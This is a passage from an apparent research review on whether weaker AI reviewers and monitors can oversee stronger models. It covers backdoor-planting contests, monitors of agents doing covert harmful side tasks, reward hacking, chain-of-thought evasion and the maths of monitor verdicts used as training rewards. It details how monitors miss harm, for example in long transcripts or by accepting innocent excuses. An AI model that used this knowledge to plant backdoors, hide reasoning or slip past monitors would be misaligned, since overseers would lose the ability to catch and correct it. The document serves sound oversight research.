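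Suppose a weak author produces a working backdoor in 40 per cent of programs and a strong author in 80 per cent, and the reviewer misses half of the working ones in both cases. The weak author then wins 20 per cent of its rounds and the strong author 40 per cent, so their ratings are about 241 and 70 points below the reviewer's. The strong author is rated about 170 points higher than the weak one, although the reviewer is just as good at spotting its backdoors.

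If this pattern held for more capable models, the author's curve would flatten once it always produced a working backdoor, because it would then win only as often as reviewers miss working backdoors. The 10 per cent estimate assumes that the curve keeps rising, so it may well be too pessimistic. It would be too optimistic if future authors learned to write subtler backdoors, a possibility these models were too weak to test.

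A more basic problem is that the reviewers saw only code with backdoors in it. A reviewer that flagged every program would have won every round, despite having a Youden's index of 0. The ratings therefore don't show whether a reviewer can tell backdoored code from clean code.

### When a chain of overseers helps

A trusted model that is too weak to oversee the most capable model might still manage a slightly stronger one, which could then oversee a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight, and the success rates in the table already assume the best number of steps. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If both curves have a slope of 1, the chance that a chain of *n* equal steps succeeds is

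$$P(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(A + \Delta/n)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

Here Δ is the total gap in general ability, and *A* is the opponent's lead within the game over an overseer of the same general ability. *A* is negative when the game favours the overseer. Some examples:

| Opponent's lead at equal ability (*A*) | Total gap (Δ) | Success with one step | Best chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 9% | one step |
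| −200 | 500 | 15% | two steps, 18% |
| −700 | 1,000 | 15% | six steps, 76% |

Dividing the gap makes each step easier but adds steps that can fail. However small the steps are, the opponent's lead never falls below *A*. If *A* is zero, the overseer has at best an even chance of winning each step, and winning several in a row is less likely than winning one lopsided contest. A chain helps only when an overseer reliably beats opponents of its own ability, as in the last row of the table, where it would win 98 per cent of such games.

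In Backdoor Code, the reviewer has the advantage when both players are weak, and the author has it when both are strong. A chain of two steps is best only over a middle range of capability gaps, and beyond that range a single step is best.

The calculation assumes that a successful step makes the stronger model fit to oversee the next one, but nothing in the experiments did that. The reviewers' verdicts did not change the authors' weights, so an author caught planting a backdoor would be just as willing to plant another. The researchers also told the models to plant backdoors, so the ratings measure how well the models can do it, not how likely they would be to try unprompted.

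### Planted and natural flaws

A reviewer used in training would mostly read code by a model that is trying to do the task, and most of the flaws would be ordinary mistakes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the usual inference that if a weaker system can judge a stronger one accurately, its feedback could improve the stronger one. A reviewer's success at finding planted backdoors supports that inference only if the same skill also helps it find ordinary mistakes.

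*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), an early study, used both planted and natural flaws to test CriticGPT, a model trained at OpenAI to point out faults in code written by ChatGPT. Paid contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's answers and were asked to check that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three tries. The natural flaws came from answers that a human rater had already marked down for a clear fault. Both sets are skewed, since the planted bugs were designed to be hard to catch and a person had already caught every natural one.

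Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones more than 80 per cent of the time on planted bugs and 63 per cent of the time on natural ones. The drop is hard to interpret because the human reviewers also did better on the natural bugs.

CriticGPT's advantage over ordinary ChatGPT was larger on planted bugs than on natural ones, and McAleese and colleagues report that it had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Yet critics trained without any planted bugs did worse on both planted and natural bugs. Training on planted bugs apparently helps a critic find natural ones, but also biases it toward the kinds of bug that were planted.

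*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) later compared natural and planted bugs in the same designs. It tested 12 models as reviewers of modules written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Each of the 42 designs had a correct module, a module that a language model had got wrong, and a copy of the correct module with one planted change, such as a swapped operator. Reviewers saw the specification and one module at a time, and could not run a simulation. Together, they missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6 per cent) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8 per cent).

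This is fairly good evidence that simple planted flaws make a reviewer look better than it is. Mahmud suggests that a planted change alters one visible symbol, while a language model's own bug is part of code it generated to look right. His planted flaws were crude, though, and a backdoor written by a capable author would be a harder test. Planting can also leave traces, and the bugs in *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) may have come with sudden changes of style that a detector could use. But when McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell edited code from unedited code, small models struggled, so careful planting seems to avoid the most obvious traces.

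*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports a far larger difference, from tests of five models on 100 planted bugs and 50 real changes to well-known software projects. Its scores are F1, which combines the share of a reviewer's findings that are correct with the share of known faults that the reviewer finds. The best model scored 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on the real changes. Differences other than planting probably explain most of that drop. The planted examples had a median length of 5 lines, against 117 for the real ones, and the answer key for the real changes marked every line the developers had altered, including formatting and unrelated tidying. The same model scored 0.364 on another set of 50 real changes, for which people had written the answer key.

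Natural flaws generally lack a reliable answer key. Whoever plants a bug knows where it is, but researchers usually identify a natural bug by a failed test, and the test may be wrong. Mahmud found that six modules labelled as buggy worked correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Before he removed them, they made up half of the bugs his reviewers had supposedly missed.

### Flaws that have already passed a check

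Even after that correction, most of Mahmud's reviewers caught over 96 per cent of the bugs in the full set of 114 designs, of which 97 were natural and 17 planted by engineers. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, found a much lower rate on short Python programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5. He counted a program as flawed only if it passed the tests Haiku could see and failed a hidden set. A reviewing model from another company caught 10.7 per cent of the flawed programs when it read each program once. With eight readings, the detection rate was 30 per cent and the false-alarm rate 16 per cent, if a program counted as flagged when any reading flagged it.

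The difference between the Python and Verilog results is more likely due to the visible tests having already removed the easy bugs than to Python being harder to review. Some of the remaining bugs were impossible for any reviewer to catch. Dong had two models rate the 57 flawed programs that none of his first three groups of reviewers flagged, and the models judged that in 44 of them the specification didn't determine the behaviour that the hidden tests required.

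McAleese and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty with problems from programming competitions. They sampled many solutions from ChatGPT, paired ones that passed the tests with ones that failed, and asked contractors to pick the one that passed in each pair. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly. The failures were ChatGPT's own mistakes, but the researchers had kept problems on which people found it hard to tell failure from success.

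Which checks a flaw has already passed may therefore matter more for a training signal than whether someone planted it. When the reward comes partly from visible tests, the policy learns to pass them, and the mistakes left for a reviewer to catch resemble Dong's flawed programs. A detection rate measured on unfiltered bugs would then overestimate how many of those mistakes the reviewer catches.

### Reviewers that reject correct code

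Mahmud's reviewers made most of their mistakes on correct code. Over the full set, they rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. GPT-4.1 flagged 98 per cent of the buggy modules and 59 per cent of the correct ones, for a Youden's index (the first rate minus the second) of 0.39. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 96.5 per cent of the buggy modules and 1.8 per cent of the correct ones, for an index of 0.95. GPT-4.1 would have scored slightly higher than Claude Haiku 5.5 on a test that contained only flawed code, and Engels and colleagues never showed their reviewers correct code.

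The false rejections also follow patterns. Reviewers misapplied rules of the language, invented requirements missing from the specification, and objected to legal constructs as bad style. When Mahmud asked three of the models for five verdicts on each module, more than 90 per cent of modules got the same verdict every time, so a majority vote didn't help. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to satisfy the invented requirements.

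The reviewer also reached some correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74 per cent of the buggy modules but identified the actual defect in only 41 per cent. A developer who used only the verdict as a reward would not notice these mistakes, and passing the wrong explanations on to the policy would teach it something false.

Counting only serious objections can also understate how much a reviewer notices. Dong replaced his reviewer with a stronger model from the same company as the author model. If only objections that the reviewer considered serious enough to block the program are counted, the detection rate over eight readings fell from 30 per cent to about 4 per cent. If every objection is counted, the stronger model had a detection rate of 59 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 34 per cent, against 35 and 19 per cent for the original reviewer. The stronger model noticed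 more faults but called few of them serious. The two models also ran with different sampling settings, which may explain part of the difference.

Developers can set a reviewer's threshold for reporting a problem to suit its use. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a later code reviewer at OpenAI. They tuned it to raise few false alarms because engineers ignore a tool that raises many. They argue that a checker used in training should instead catch as many mistakes as possible, and that using one model for both jobs risks failing at both.

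Their reviewer also found a smaller share of known faults in code by OpenAI's Codex than in code by people, and the share for Codex's code fell faster when the reviewer had less time to think. This is a warning because a reviewer used in training would read model-written code. However, Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model, and the test covered only faults that people had already confirmed.

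None of these studies shows how well a weak reviewer finds natural flaws in a strong author's code. The experiment with a measured gap in capability used only planted flaws, and the studies of natural flaws didn't test a reviewer clearly weaker than the author. CriticGPT started from the same model as the ChatGPT version whose code it reviewed, and most of Mahmud's reviewers are probably stronger than the Qwen2.5-Coder models that wrote most of his bugs.

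These studies also did not test whether catching more mistakes leads to a better policy. McAleese and colleagues write that the ideal evaluation would train models with and without the critic's help and compare the code they produce. They considered this too expensive and assumed that better bug-catching would improve the policy. They also write that it might not, because a critic can introduce its own consistent biases into the training data.

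## Weaker monitors reading the transcripts of coding and command-line agents

A code reviewer can usually read everything it has to judge, but a command-line agent's monitor may have to find the few commands that matter among hundreds of routine ones. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), running the most capable monitors on all traffic is so expensive that developers often apply cheaper ones broadly and keep the stronger ones for riskier activity. Some tests of these monitors use an agent that is clearly more capable than its monitor, which the studies of natural flaws in code did not. However, the agent in these tests usually does harm only because the experimenters told it to.

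### Scoring steps and scoring runs

A step-level monitor scores each command as the agent issues it, while a run-level monitor reads the transcript and gives the whole run one score. Only the step-level monitor can stop an agent partway through. For this reason, *StepShield*, a benchmark described in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), scores monitors on when they detect harm as well as whether they do.

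Harm can come from a sequence of steps that each look ordinary. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a secret, writes a public file and then publishes it. Each command is common in software work, but together they leak the secret. A monitor that sees one command at a time could pass all three. A monitor that also sees the earlier commands can catch the leak, but it must reread a growing transcript at every step. Over a run of 100 steps, it reads 5,050 steps instead of 100.

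False alarms also add up. Suppose a single flagged step is enough to flag the run. If the monitor wrongly flags each harmless step with probability *a*, independently of the others, the probability that it flags a harmless run of *n* steps is

$$1 - (1 - a)^n$$

If false alarms are independent and occur at a rate of 1 per cent per step, the monitor flags about 63 per cent of harmless runs of 100 steps. To flag only 5 per cent of them, it would need a rate of about one false alarm in 2,000 steps. Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic, because a monitor that misreads a harmless command will tend to misread it every time, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer runs. If every step in an affected run raised a false alarm, the monitor would flag only 1 per cent of runs.

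The chance of detection accumulates across steps in the same way. A monitor that catches a harmful step 30 per cent of the time has an 83 per cent chance of catching at least one of five, again assuming independence. Step-level monitoring is therefore better at catching an agent that misbehaves repeatedly than one that issues a single harmful command in a long run.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, measured how false alarms accumulate, though in written solutions to hard physics problems rather than in agent transcripts. When eight monitors judged the solutions one step at a time, the weaker ones raised the most false alarms. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged about 82 per cent of the sound solutions, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 flagged about 3 per cent. DeepSeek V4 Flash also identified the first wrong step in only 28 per cent of the faulty solutions.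 Step-level monitors also can't see how a solution ends, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of accumulation.

Some monitors have no usable threshold. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tests step-level monitors on SHADE-Arena, a set of long agent tasks in which some runs include a hidden harmful task. One monitor, GPT-6.1 Sol, gave the maximum score of 100 so often that for some agents no threshold produced a low false-alarm rate. If 3 per cent of harmless steps score 100, the monitor must either flag all of those steps or flag nothing. A grader that scored this way would be unable to rank the attempts it gave 100. Another monitor, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to judge many steps, and counting its refusals as "not suspicious" lowered its area under the curve to chance or below. Neither is a weak model, so greater capability doesn't guarantee usable scores.

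For training, it matters which step the monitor flags. When an algorithm such as GRPO gives each run a single score, a penalty for one bad command in a run of 100 also falls on the 99 good ones. Scoring each step could be more precise, but only if the monitor penalizes the right command. A run-level detection rate doesn't test this, since it also counts bad runs that the monitor flagged because of an innocent command. HackBench, a stricter test in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), requires monitors to read full transcripts of agents doing research tasks and identify by number the commands that gained reward by subverting the measurement.

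### Long transcripts

A run-level monitor avoids accumulating false alarms, but it has to assess the whole transcript accurately. In *SHADE-Arena* (Kutasov, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the best monitor tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an area under the curve of 0.87. Typical mistakes included accepting a clearly false justification for a harmful act and giving too much weight to small slips in a harmless run.

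Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested whether longer transcripts make this worse. They used one SHADE-Arena task, in which an agent reads a user's emails and pays her debts to friends, and padded the transcripts with irrelevant email and file searches until some exceeded 50,000 tokens. They paired each run containing a violation, such as a payment to the wrong person, with a harmless run that was otherwise identical. Claude monitors gave each run a suspicion score from 1 to 5.

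In the longest transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave bad and harmless runs almost the same average score. In transcripts of more than 30,000 tokens, the monitors sometimes scored harmless runs higher than bad ones, so they had not simply become lenient. The researchers also tried splitting the work between two calls to the model, one to list the relevant facts in neutral terms and another to judge only that list. This raised the difference between the averages above 1.5 points for most types of violation, but Claude Haiku 3.5, the weakest model tested, gained little on the more complex types.

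The comparison overstates the advantage of the two-stage method, because its first stage had a separate prompt for each type of violation, which told the monitor roughly what to look for. The ordinary monitor had only general instructions to find suspicious behaviour. These also said that actions without explicit authorisation are not suspicious in themselves, which may explain why it did badly on some violations regardless of transcript length. Still, long transcripts also cause problems in other experiments and for newer models. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) cites work by Martin and Roger in which frontier monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

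A similar division of labour helped with much shorter material. In *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* (Arike, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), one model picked out suspicious excerpts and another scored the run from only those excerpts and the task description. On a set of single-step coding problems, with GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, this raised the detection rate at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate by 16.8 percentage points over the next-best method. With GPT-4.1-mini extracting and the larger GPT-4.1 scoring, the gain was 31.5 points. The method did less well on SHADE-Arena because the extracting model quite often classified the harmful task as innocent and left out the most suspicious passages.

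*Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (2026) uses much the same division to judge whether a phone agent has completed its task. An open model of moderate ability records what each step did, then checks that record against the conditions in the user's request. This judgment is closer to a training signal than a suspicion score is, because it measures whether the agent completed the task.

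### Six weak monitors and a stronger command-line agent

*Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of weak monitors on a strong agent. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, did system administration at a command line, and in 1,037 runs it also carried out a covert harmful task. The six monitors were markedly weaker models, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They saw the agent's commands but not its reasoning, and the researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5 per cent of 620 harmless runs.

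The monitors used the extract-and-evaluate method, with and without hints. Most of the hints came from ordinary programs that linked commands touching the same file, marked security-sensitive actions, and compared the agent's actions with a list of permitted operations that a separate model had drawn up from the task description. Hints raised the area under the curve for all six monitors, by as much as 0.21 for the weakest, and raised the detection rate for five. Qwen3.6-Flash reached 51.8 per cent, which Ben-Levi and colleagues call particularly impressive.

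That would still produce mostly false alarms if bad runs were rare. With 10 in 1,000, fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. These bad runs were deliberately made hard to detect, however, so a careless agent would be easier to catch.

The causes of the misses are more informative about training than the detection rate is. Ben-Levi and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 classify 1,200 failures by monitors given no hints, 200 for each model. The monitor missed the harmful act entirely in 621 cases and identified only part of it in 34. In the other 545, or 45 per cent, it identified the harm but accepted an innocent explanation (273) or gave too low a score (272). In these cases the monitor may describe the harm correctly but still score the run as harmless, and a reward would use the score.

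Weighing the evidence also seems to need more capability than finding it. Ben-Levi and colleagues swapped a stronger model into each stage separately, keeping the hints:

| Model that selects steps | Model that scores them | Area under the curve | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.68 | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.71 | 31% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3.6-Flash | 0.79 | 46% |
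| Qwen3.6-Flash | Qwen3.6-Flash | 0.81 | 51% |

The test used only 200 harmless runs, and the threshold depended on about ten of them, so the detection rates are noisy. But swapping in GPT-5.4-mini gave the same pattern. A better selector left the area under the curve at 0.68, and a better scorer raised it to 0.80.

### Methods that help some monitors more than others

Other ways of organising the monitoring have had uneven results. *No One Monitor Fits All*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares five monitor models using five strategies, including forms of interrogation and debate, on two types of agent task. GPT-5 needed only to read the transcript directly. GPT-4o gained 0.31 in area under the curve from "blind debate", in which the judging model reads the debaters' arguments but not the transcript. The weaker GPT-4o-mini gained less, whatever the strategy.

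A gain of 0.31 is very large, but the area can't exceed 1, so GPT-4o must have started at 0.69 or lower. In blind debate, the debaters do the reading, so the result depends on their ability as well as the judge's. With 25 combinations of model and strategy for each type of task, some of the differences are probably due to chance. The finding about GPT-4o-mini is still discouraging, because a strategy that mainly helps stronger monitors does little to close the gap between a weak monitor and a strong agent.

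This result conflicts with those from filtering and hints. Arike and colleagues found that smaller monitors gained more from selected excerpts, and in Ben-Levi and colleagues' test the weakest monitors gained most from hints. Part of the reason is that weak monitors have more room to improve, but the kind of help may matter more. Hints do part of the analysis before the monitor starts reading, and excerpts give it less to read. In a debate, a weak judge still has to decide which of two arguments is better, which may be what it is bad at.

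Combining monitors is another option. *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* reports on 12 versions of GPT-4.1-mini, with different prompts or fine-tuning, that looked for code that passed the standard tests but failed on inputs chosen to break it. The best combination of three different versions improved detection performance 2.4 times as much as three identical ones did. Repeating the same monitor averages out only the errors that vary between readings. When Ben-Levi and colleagues averaged five scores from Qwen3.6-Flash, its detection rate rose modestly, from 51 to 60 per cent. A different monitor can also correct errors that the first one makes every time. Such errors were the main problem with Mahmud's circuit reviewers.

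Kale, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents*, found that a weaker model can monitor a stronger agent if researchers organise its reading of the transcript well, but that detection falls when the agent knows it is being monitored.

### Cheating and honest failure

In these tests, the harmless runs mostly come from an agent doing its job. A policy in training also fails often, and a monitor that mistakes failure for cheating would penalize honest failures. Kezendirane tested this distinction with an agent that had to reconcile fictional orders with delivery records. The agent could see a completion score and could raise it without doing the work. Llama 3.1 8B tried to cheat in 14 of 60 runs and failed honestly in 35.

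| Monitor | Cheating runs flagged (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, one prompt | 4 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, another prompt | 13 | 20 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Program with two fixed rules | 14 | 1 | 0.97 |

Changing the prompt made the small monitor stricter or more lenient but hardly better at telling cheating from honest work. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) likewise reports a consistent trade-off between misses and false alarms across 22 models. Giving the small monitor more evidence made things worse. With the stricter prompt, adding a list of what each command had changed raised its false alarms on honest failures from 10 to 20. In a later set of runs, it flagged 48 per cent of honest failures and 35 per cent of honest successes, so it was often reacting to something other than cheating or even failure.

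The samples are small, and this is not a weak-to-strong experiment, because the small monitor was the same model as the agent and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was much better at the task than that model. If anything, the small monitor had an easier job than a monitor reading a stronger agent's work would have.

A scripted agent cheated in a way that neither the prompts nor the rules mentioned, raising its completion score by adding extra orders to its list and finishing those. Gemini flagged none of 25 such runs, although it usually described the extra work correctly. The small monitor flagged all 25 and none of 25 honest failures, but every explanation it gave was false because it described the added orders as removed. Those explanations would have been useless as feedback on what the agent did wrong. With the list of what each command had changed, the small monitor also flagged 15 of the honest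 failures.

The fixed rules also missed all 25 runs. They had done well on the known forms of cheating because their author wrote them to catch those forms. A developer who can write a rule for a case hardly needs a model to monitor it. A model's value as a grader therefore depends on the cases that no rule covers, and both models judged those cases unreliably.

### Dependence on visible reasoning

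Many monitors read the agent's chain of thought along with its commands. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why this should help. Training rewards an agent for its output, so the output may hide an intention to misbehave, but the agent has less reason to hide that intention in reasoning that isn't directly rewarded. In early tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, monitors caught more of GPT-5's hidden side tasks when they could read its reasoning (*Early work on monitorability evaluations*, 2026).

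Showing a monitor more of the agent's reasoning doesn't always improve its performance. Arike and colleagues compared monitors that saw only actions, only reasoning, both, or selected excerpts, in eight pairings of a monitor with a set of tasks. Actions alone were never the best input and were the worst in five pairings. Seeing everything was best in only one pairing, and excerpts were best in the other seven. The agents often stated their harmful task openly, and the monitor then mistook it for a user request, even though its input included the user's actual instructions.

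Reading an agent's reasoning may stop helping a monitor once that reasoning is used in training. Yeadon and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which training against a monitor produced reasoning that evaded it. A developer can try to prevent this by letting the monitor read the reasoning while hiding it from the graders that set the reward. OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning in some of its training runs. Redwood Research, an organisation that works on AI control, reviewed the disclosure, and its reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences (*A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*).

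If developers do keep the two apart, a detection rate measured with the reasoning visible is weak evidence of how well the same model would work as a grader. The grader would see only the actions, which were usually the least informative input in Arike and colleagues' comparison. The detection rate from actions alone is the better guide to training, even though it is usually lower.

The reasoning itself may also become less informative from one agent to the next. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues (2025) note that detection depends both on how much a model's output reveals and on how well the monitor can extract it. Their measure is the detection rate multiplied by the share of harmless cases the monitor does not flag. A coin toss scores 0.25 on this measure and 0 on Youden's index. OpenAI reported in its research summary, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, that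 reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not appear to make models meaningfully harder to monitor.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when instructed to. OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from such adversarial tests. But the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports lower monitorability on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which include conditions without any pressure to evade. Some safety experts, more worried about Astra's successors, told Fortune for *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) that Astra's design could set a precedent for models that do more of their reasoning out of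 sight.

OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. A monitor of Astra may therefore have fewer bad runs to catch, and each one may be harder to detect. Even with the same monitor and tasks, the detection rate on Sol's transcripts would be a poor estimate of the rate on Astra's.

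## What a monitor's error rates mean when its verdict becomes the reward

A developer can turn a monitor into a grader by giving each attempt a reward of 1 if the monitor lets it pass and 0 if the monitor flags it. Most research on such pass-or-fail rewards concerns verifiers, which are programs or models that accept or reject an answer, for instance by running tests on a piece of code. A "positive" verdict from a verifier means that the work is good, while a "positive" verdict from a monitor means that it looks bad, so the names of the errors change places:

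| What happens | In monitor research | In verifier research | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad attempt passes | miss | false positive | Bad work earns a reward |
| A good attempt fails | false alarm | false negative | Good work earns nothing |

Youden's index is the same in both vocabularies. A monitor with detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f* passes a share 1 − *f* of good attempts and a share 1 − *d* of bad ones. Subtracting the second share from the first gives

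$$J = (1 - f) - (1 - d) = d - f$$

The monitor in the earlier example has a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, so it passes 20 per cent of bad attempts and 95 per cent of good ones. The difference between either pair of rates gives a *J* of 0.75.

### From error rates to the speed of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens to a policy trained with GRPO when the monitor's verdict is the reward. They consider a single task on which the policy makes a bad attempt with probability *p*, the bad share. They assume that the monitor's errors are random, so it is no more likely to miss one bad attempt than another, or to flag one good attempt than another.

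The average reward is then

$$q = (1 - p)(1 - f) + p(1 - d) = (1 - f) - Jp$$

Because each reward is either 0 or 1, the standard deviation is σ(*p*) = √(*q*(1 − *q*)). Good attempts earn 1 − *f* on average and bad ones earn 1 − *d*, so GRPO's formula gives them average advantages of

$$A_{\text{good}} = \frac{Jp}{\sigma(p)}, \qquad A_{\text{bad}} = -\frac{J(1 - p)}{\sigma(p)}$$

The gap between them is *J*/σ(*p*). To see what this gap does to the policy, write the bad share as *p* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>), where *z* is a number that training can adjust. A bad attempt moves *z* by its advantage times 1 − *p*, and a good attempt moves it by its advantage times −*p*, in both cases scaled by the learning rate η. Bad attempts occur with probability *p* and good ones with probability 1 − *p*, so the average movement is

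$$\Delta z = \eta\left[p(1-p)A_{\text{bad}} - (1-p)p\,A_{\text{good}}\right] = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p(1-p)$$

A small change in *z* changes *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. Multiplying by this factor gives the speed at which the bad share changes:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right-hand side except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines the direction of training. If *J* is positive, good attempts get more reward on average and the bad share shrinks towards zero. If *J* is zero, both kinds get the same reward on average and training favours neither. If *J* is negative, the monitor flags good attempts more often than bad ones, and the policy gets worse until it always fails.

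Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors affect how fast the model learns but don't change the final result as long as *J* is positive. This holds when training has no penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the penalty, the bad share settles between zero and its starting value, and a lower *J* leaves it higher, so extra training can't fully make up for a poor monitor.

### A test on programming problems

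Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems. Unit tests supplied the true verdicts, and the researchers flipped some of them at random to imitate a faulty verifier. The policy made eight attempts at each problem, and every setting had five runs of 1,410 updates. Before training, the model solved 12.8 per cent of a separate set of problems at the first attempt. The results after training, with the error rates converted to those of a monitor, were:

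| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | *J* | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 80% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 40% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning clearly changes at zero, since even a *J* of −0.1 destroyed almost all of the model's ability to solve the problems. The experiment is weaker evidence about the final result of learning, because it stopped after two passes through the data, when the runs with errors were still behind the clean one. For a developer with a fixed budget, slower learning produces a worse model.

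Although both graders had a *J* of 0.3, the policy learned more from the one that flagged every bad attempt and 70 per cent of the good ones than from the one that caught only 30 per cent of bad attempts but never raised a false alarm. Someone reviewing flags by hand would strongly prefer the second grader, since every flag would be right.

The σ in the formula can explain this difference. At a bad share of 0.87, roughly where the model started, the stricter grader gives few rewards, so the standard deviation σ is small and *J*/σ is about 1.55, compared with 0.68 for the more lenient grader. Rad and colleagues instead relate the difference to the speed of learning late in training, but that part of their theory favours the grader without false alarms.

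### Different thresholds for audits and for training

A monitor can have quite different error rates at different thresholds. In a hypothetical example, a cautious threshold gives a detection rate of 60 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and a looser one gives 90 and 20 per cent. Among 1,000 actions, 10 of them bad, the cautious threshold produces about 16 flags, 6 of them on bad actions. The looser one produces about 207 flags, 9 of them on bad actions.

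If people have time to review only 16 flagged actions, the cautious threshold is better. They would find all 6 of the bad actions it flags, whereas 16 flags picked at random from the looser monitor's 207 would include fewer than one bad action on average. But *J* is 0.59 at the cautious threshold and 0.70 at the looser one, so in GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, the looser threshold pushes the policy about 19 per cent harder, whatever the share of bad actions.

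Standard GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, so which threshold works better depends on how often the policy fails. When half of its attempts are bad, the looser threshold reduces the bad share about 10 per cent faster. When about 37 per cent are bad, the two are equally fast. When 10 per cent are bad, the cautious threshold is nearly 50 per cent faster, because almost every attempt now earns a reward and GRPO magnifies the effect of the few that don't. The best threshold for training can therefore differ from the best one for an audit, and it can change as the policy improves.

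Researchers also disagree on this choice. Some recommend maximising *J* and others recommend precision, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of faulty verifiers. For a verifier, precision is the share of rewarded attempts that are really good. When half of all attempts are bad, precision is about 71 per cent at the cautious threshold and 89 per cent at the looser one, so it favours the looser threshold. Auditors usually use "precision" to mean the share of flags that are right, which favours the cautious threshold.

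### Why rare failures are hard to train away

The factor *p*²(1 − *p*)² makes learning slow when nearly all attempts have the same outcome. The policy needs both good and bad attempts to compare, and a probability that is already close to zero moves little in response to any one update. Take the monitor with 80 per cent detection and 5 per cent false alarms again, and leave out the learning rate:

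| Bad share | σ | *J*/σ | *p*²(1 − *p*)² | Speed of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.494 | 1.52 | 0.0625 | 0.0948 |
| 0.01 | 0.233 | 3.22 | 0.000098 | 0.000316 |

By this arithmetic, the bad share shrinks about 300 times more slowly at 1 per cent than at 50 per cent. The practical difference is smaller because there is also less left to remove, and relative to its current size the bad share shrinks about six times more slowly. Cutting it from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent takes about ten times as many updates as cutting it from 50 per cent to 25 per cent, and each halving after that takes roughly twice as many updates as the one before.

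By then, most of the monitor's flags are also false alarms. When 1 per cent of attempts are bad, only about one flag in seven falls on a bad attempt, as in the earlier audit example. The other six withhold reward from good work. If the false alarms are random, their effects cancel out over many updates, but a training run may not be long enough for that.

The formula applies to one task at a time, so how quickly training can reduce an overall failure rate of 1 per cent depends on how the failures are spread across tasks. If the policy fails 1 per cent of the time on every task, progress will be slow. If it fails half the time on 2 per cent of tasks and never on the rest, the overall rate is the same, but training can reduce it much faster. Real models also generalise across tasks, which the formula ignores, so training on common failures might reduce similar rare ones.

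A monitor does more good by blocking rare and destructive commands than by supplying rewards. If its verdict is used only as a reward, such a command runs and does its harm before training makes similar commands slightly less likely.

### Errors that a policy can learn to use

The formula depends on errors being random. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which depend only on whether an attempt is good or bad, from systematic ones, which also depend on some other property, such as the format of an answer. A systematic error is exploitable if it rewards bad attempts that have a certain property and the policy can produce that property often enough for training to reinforce it.

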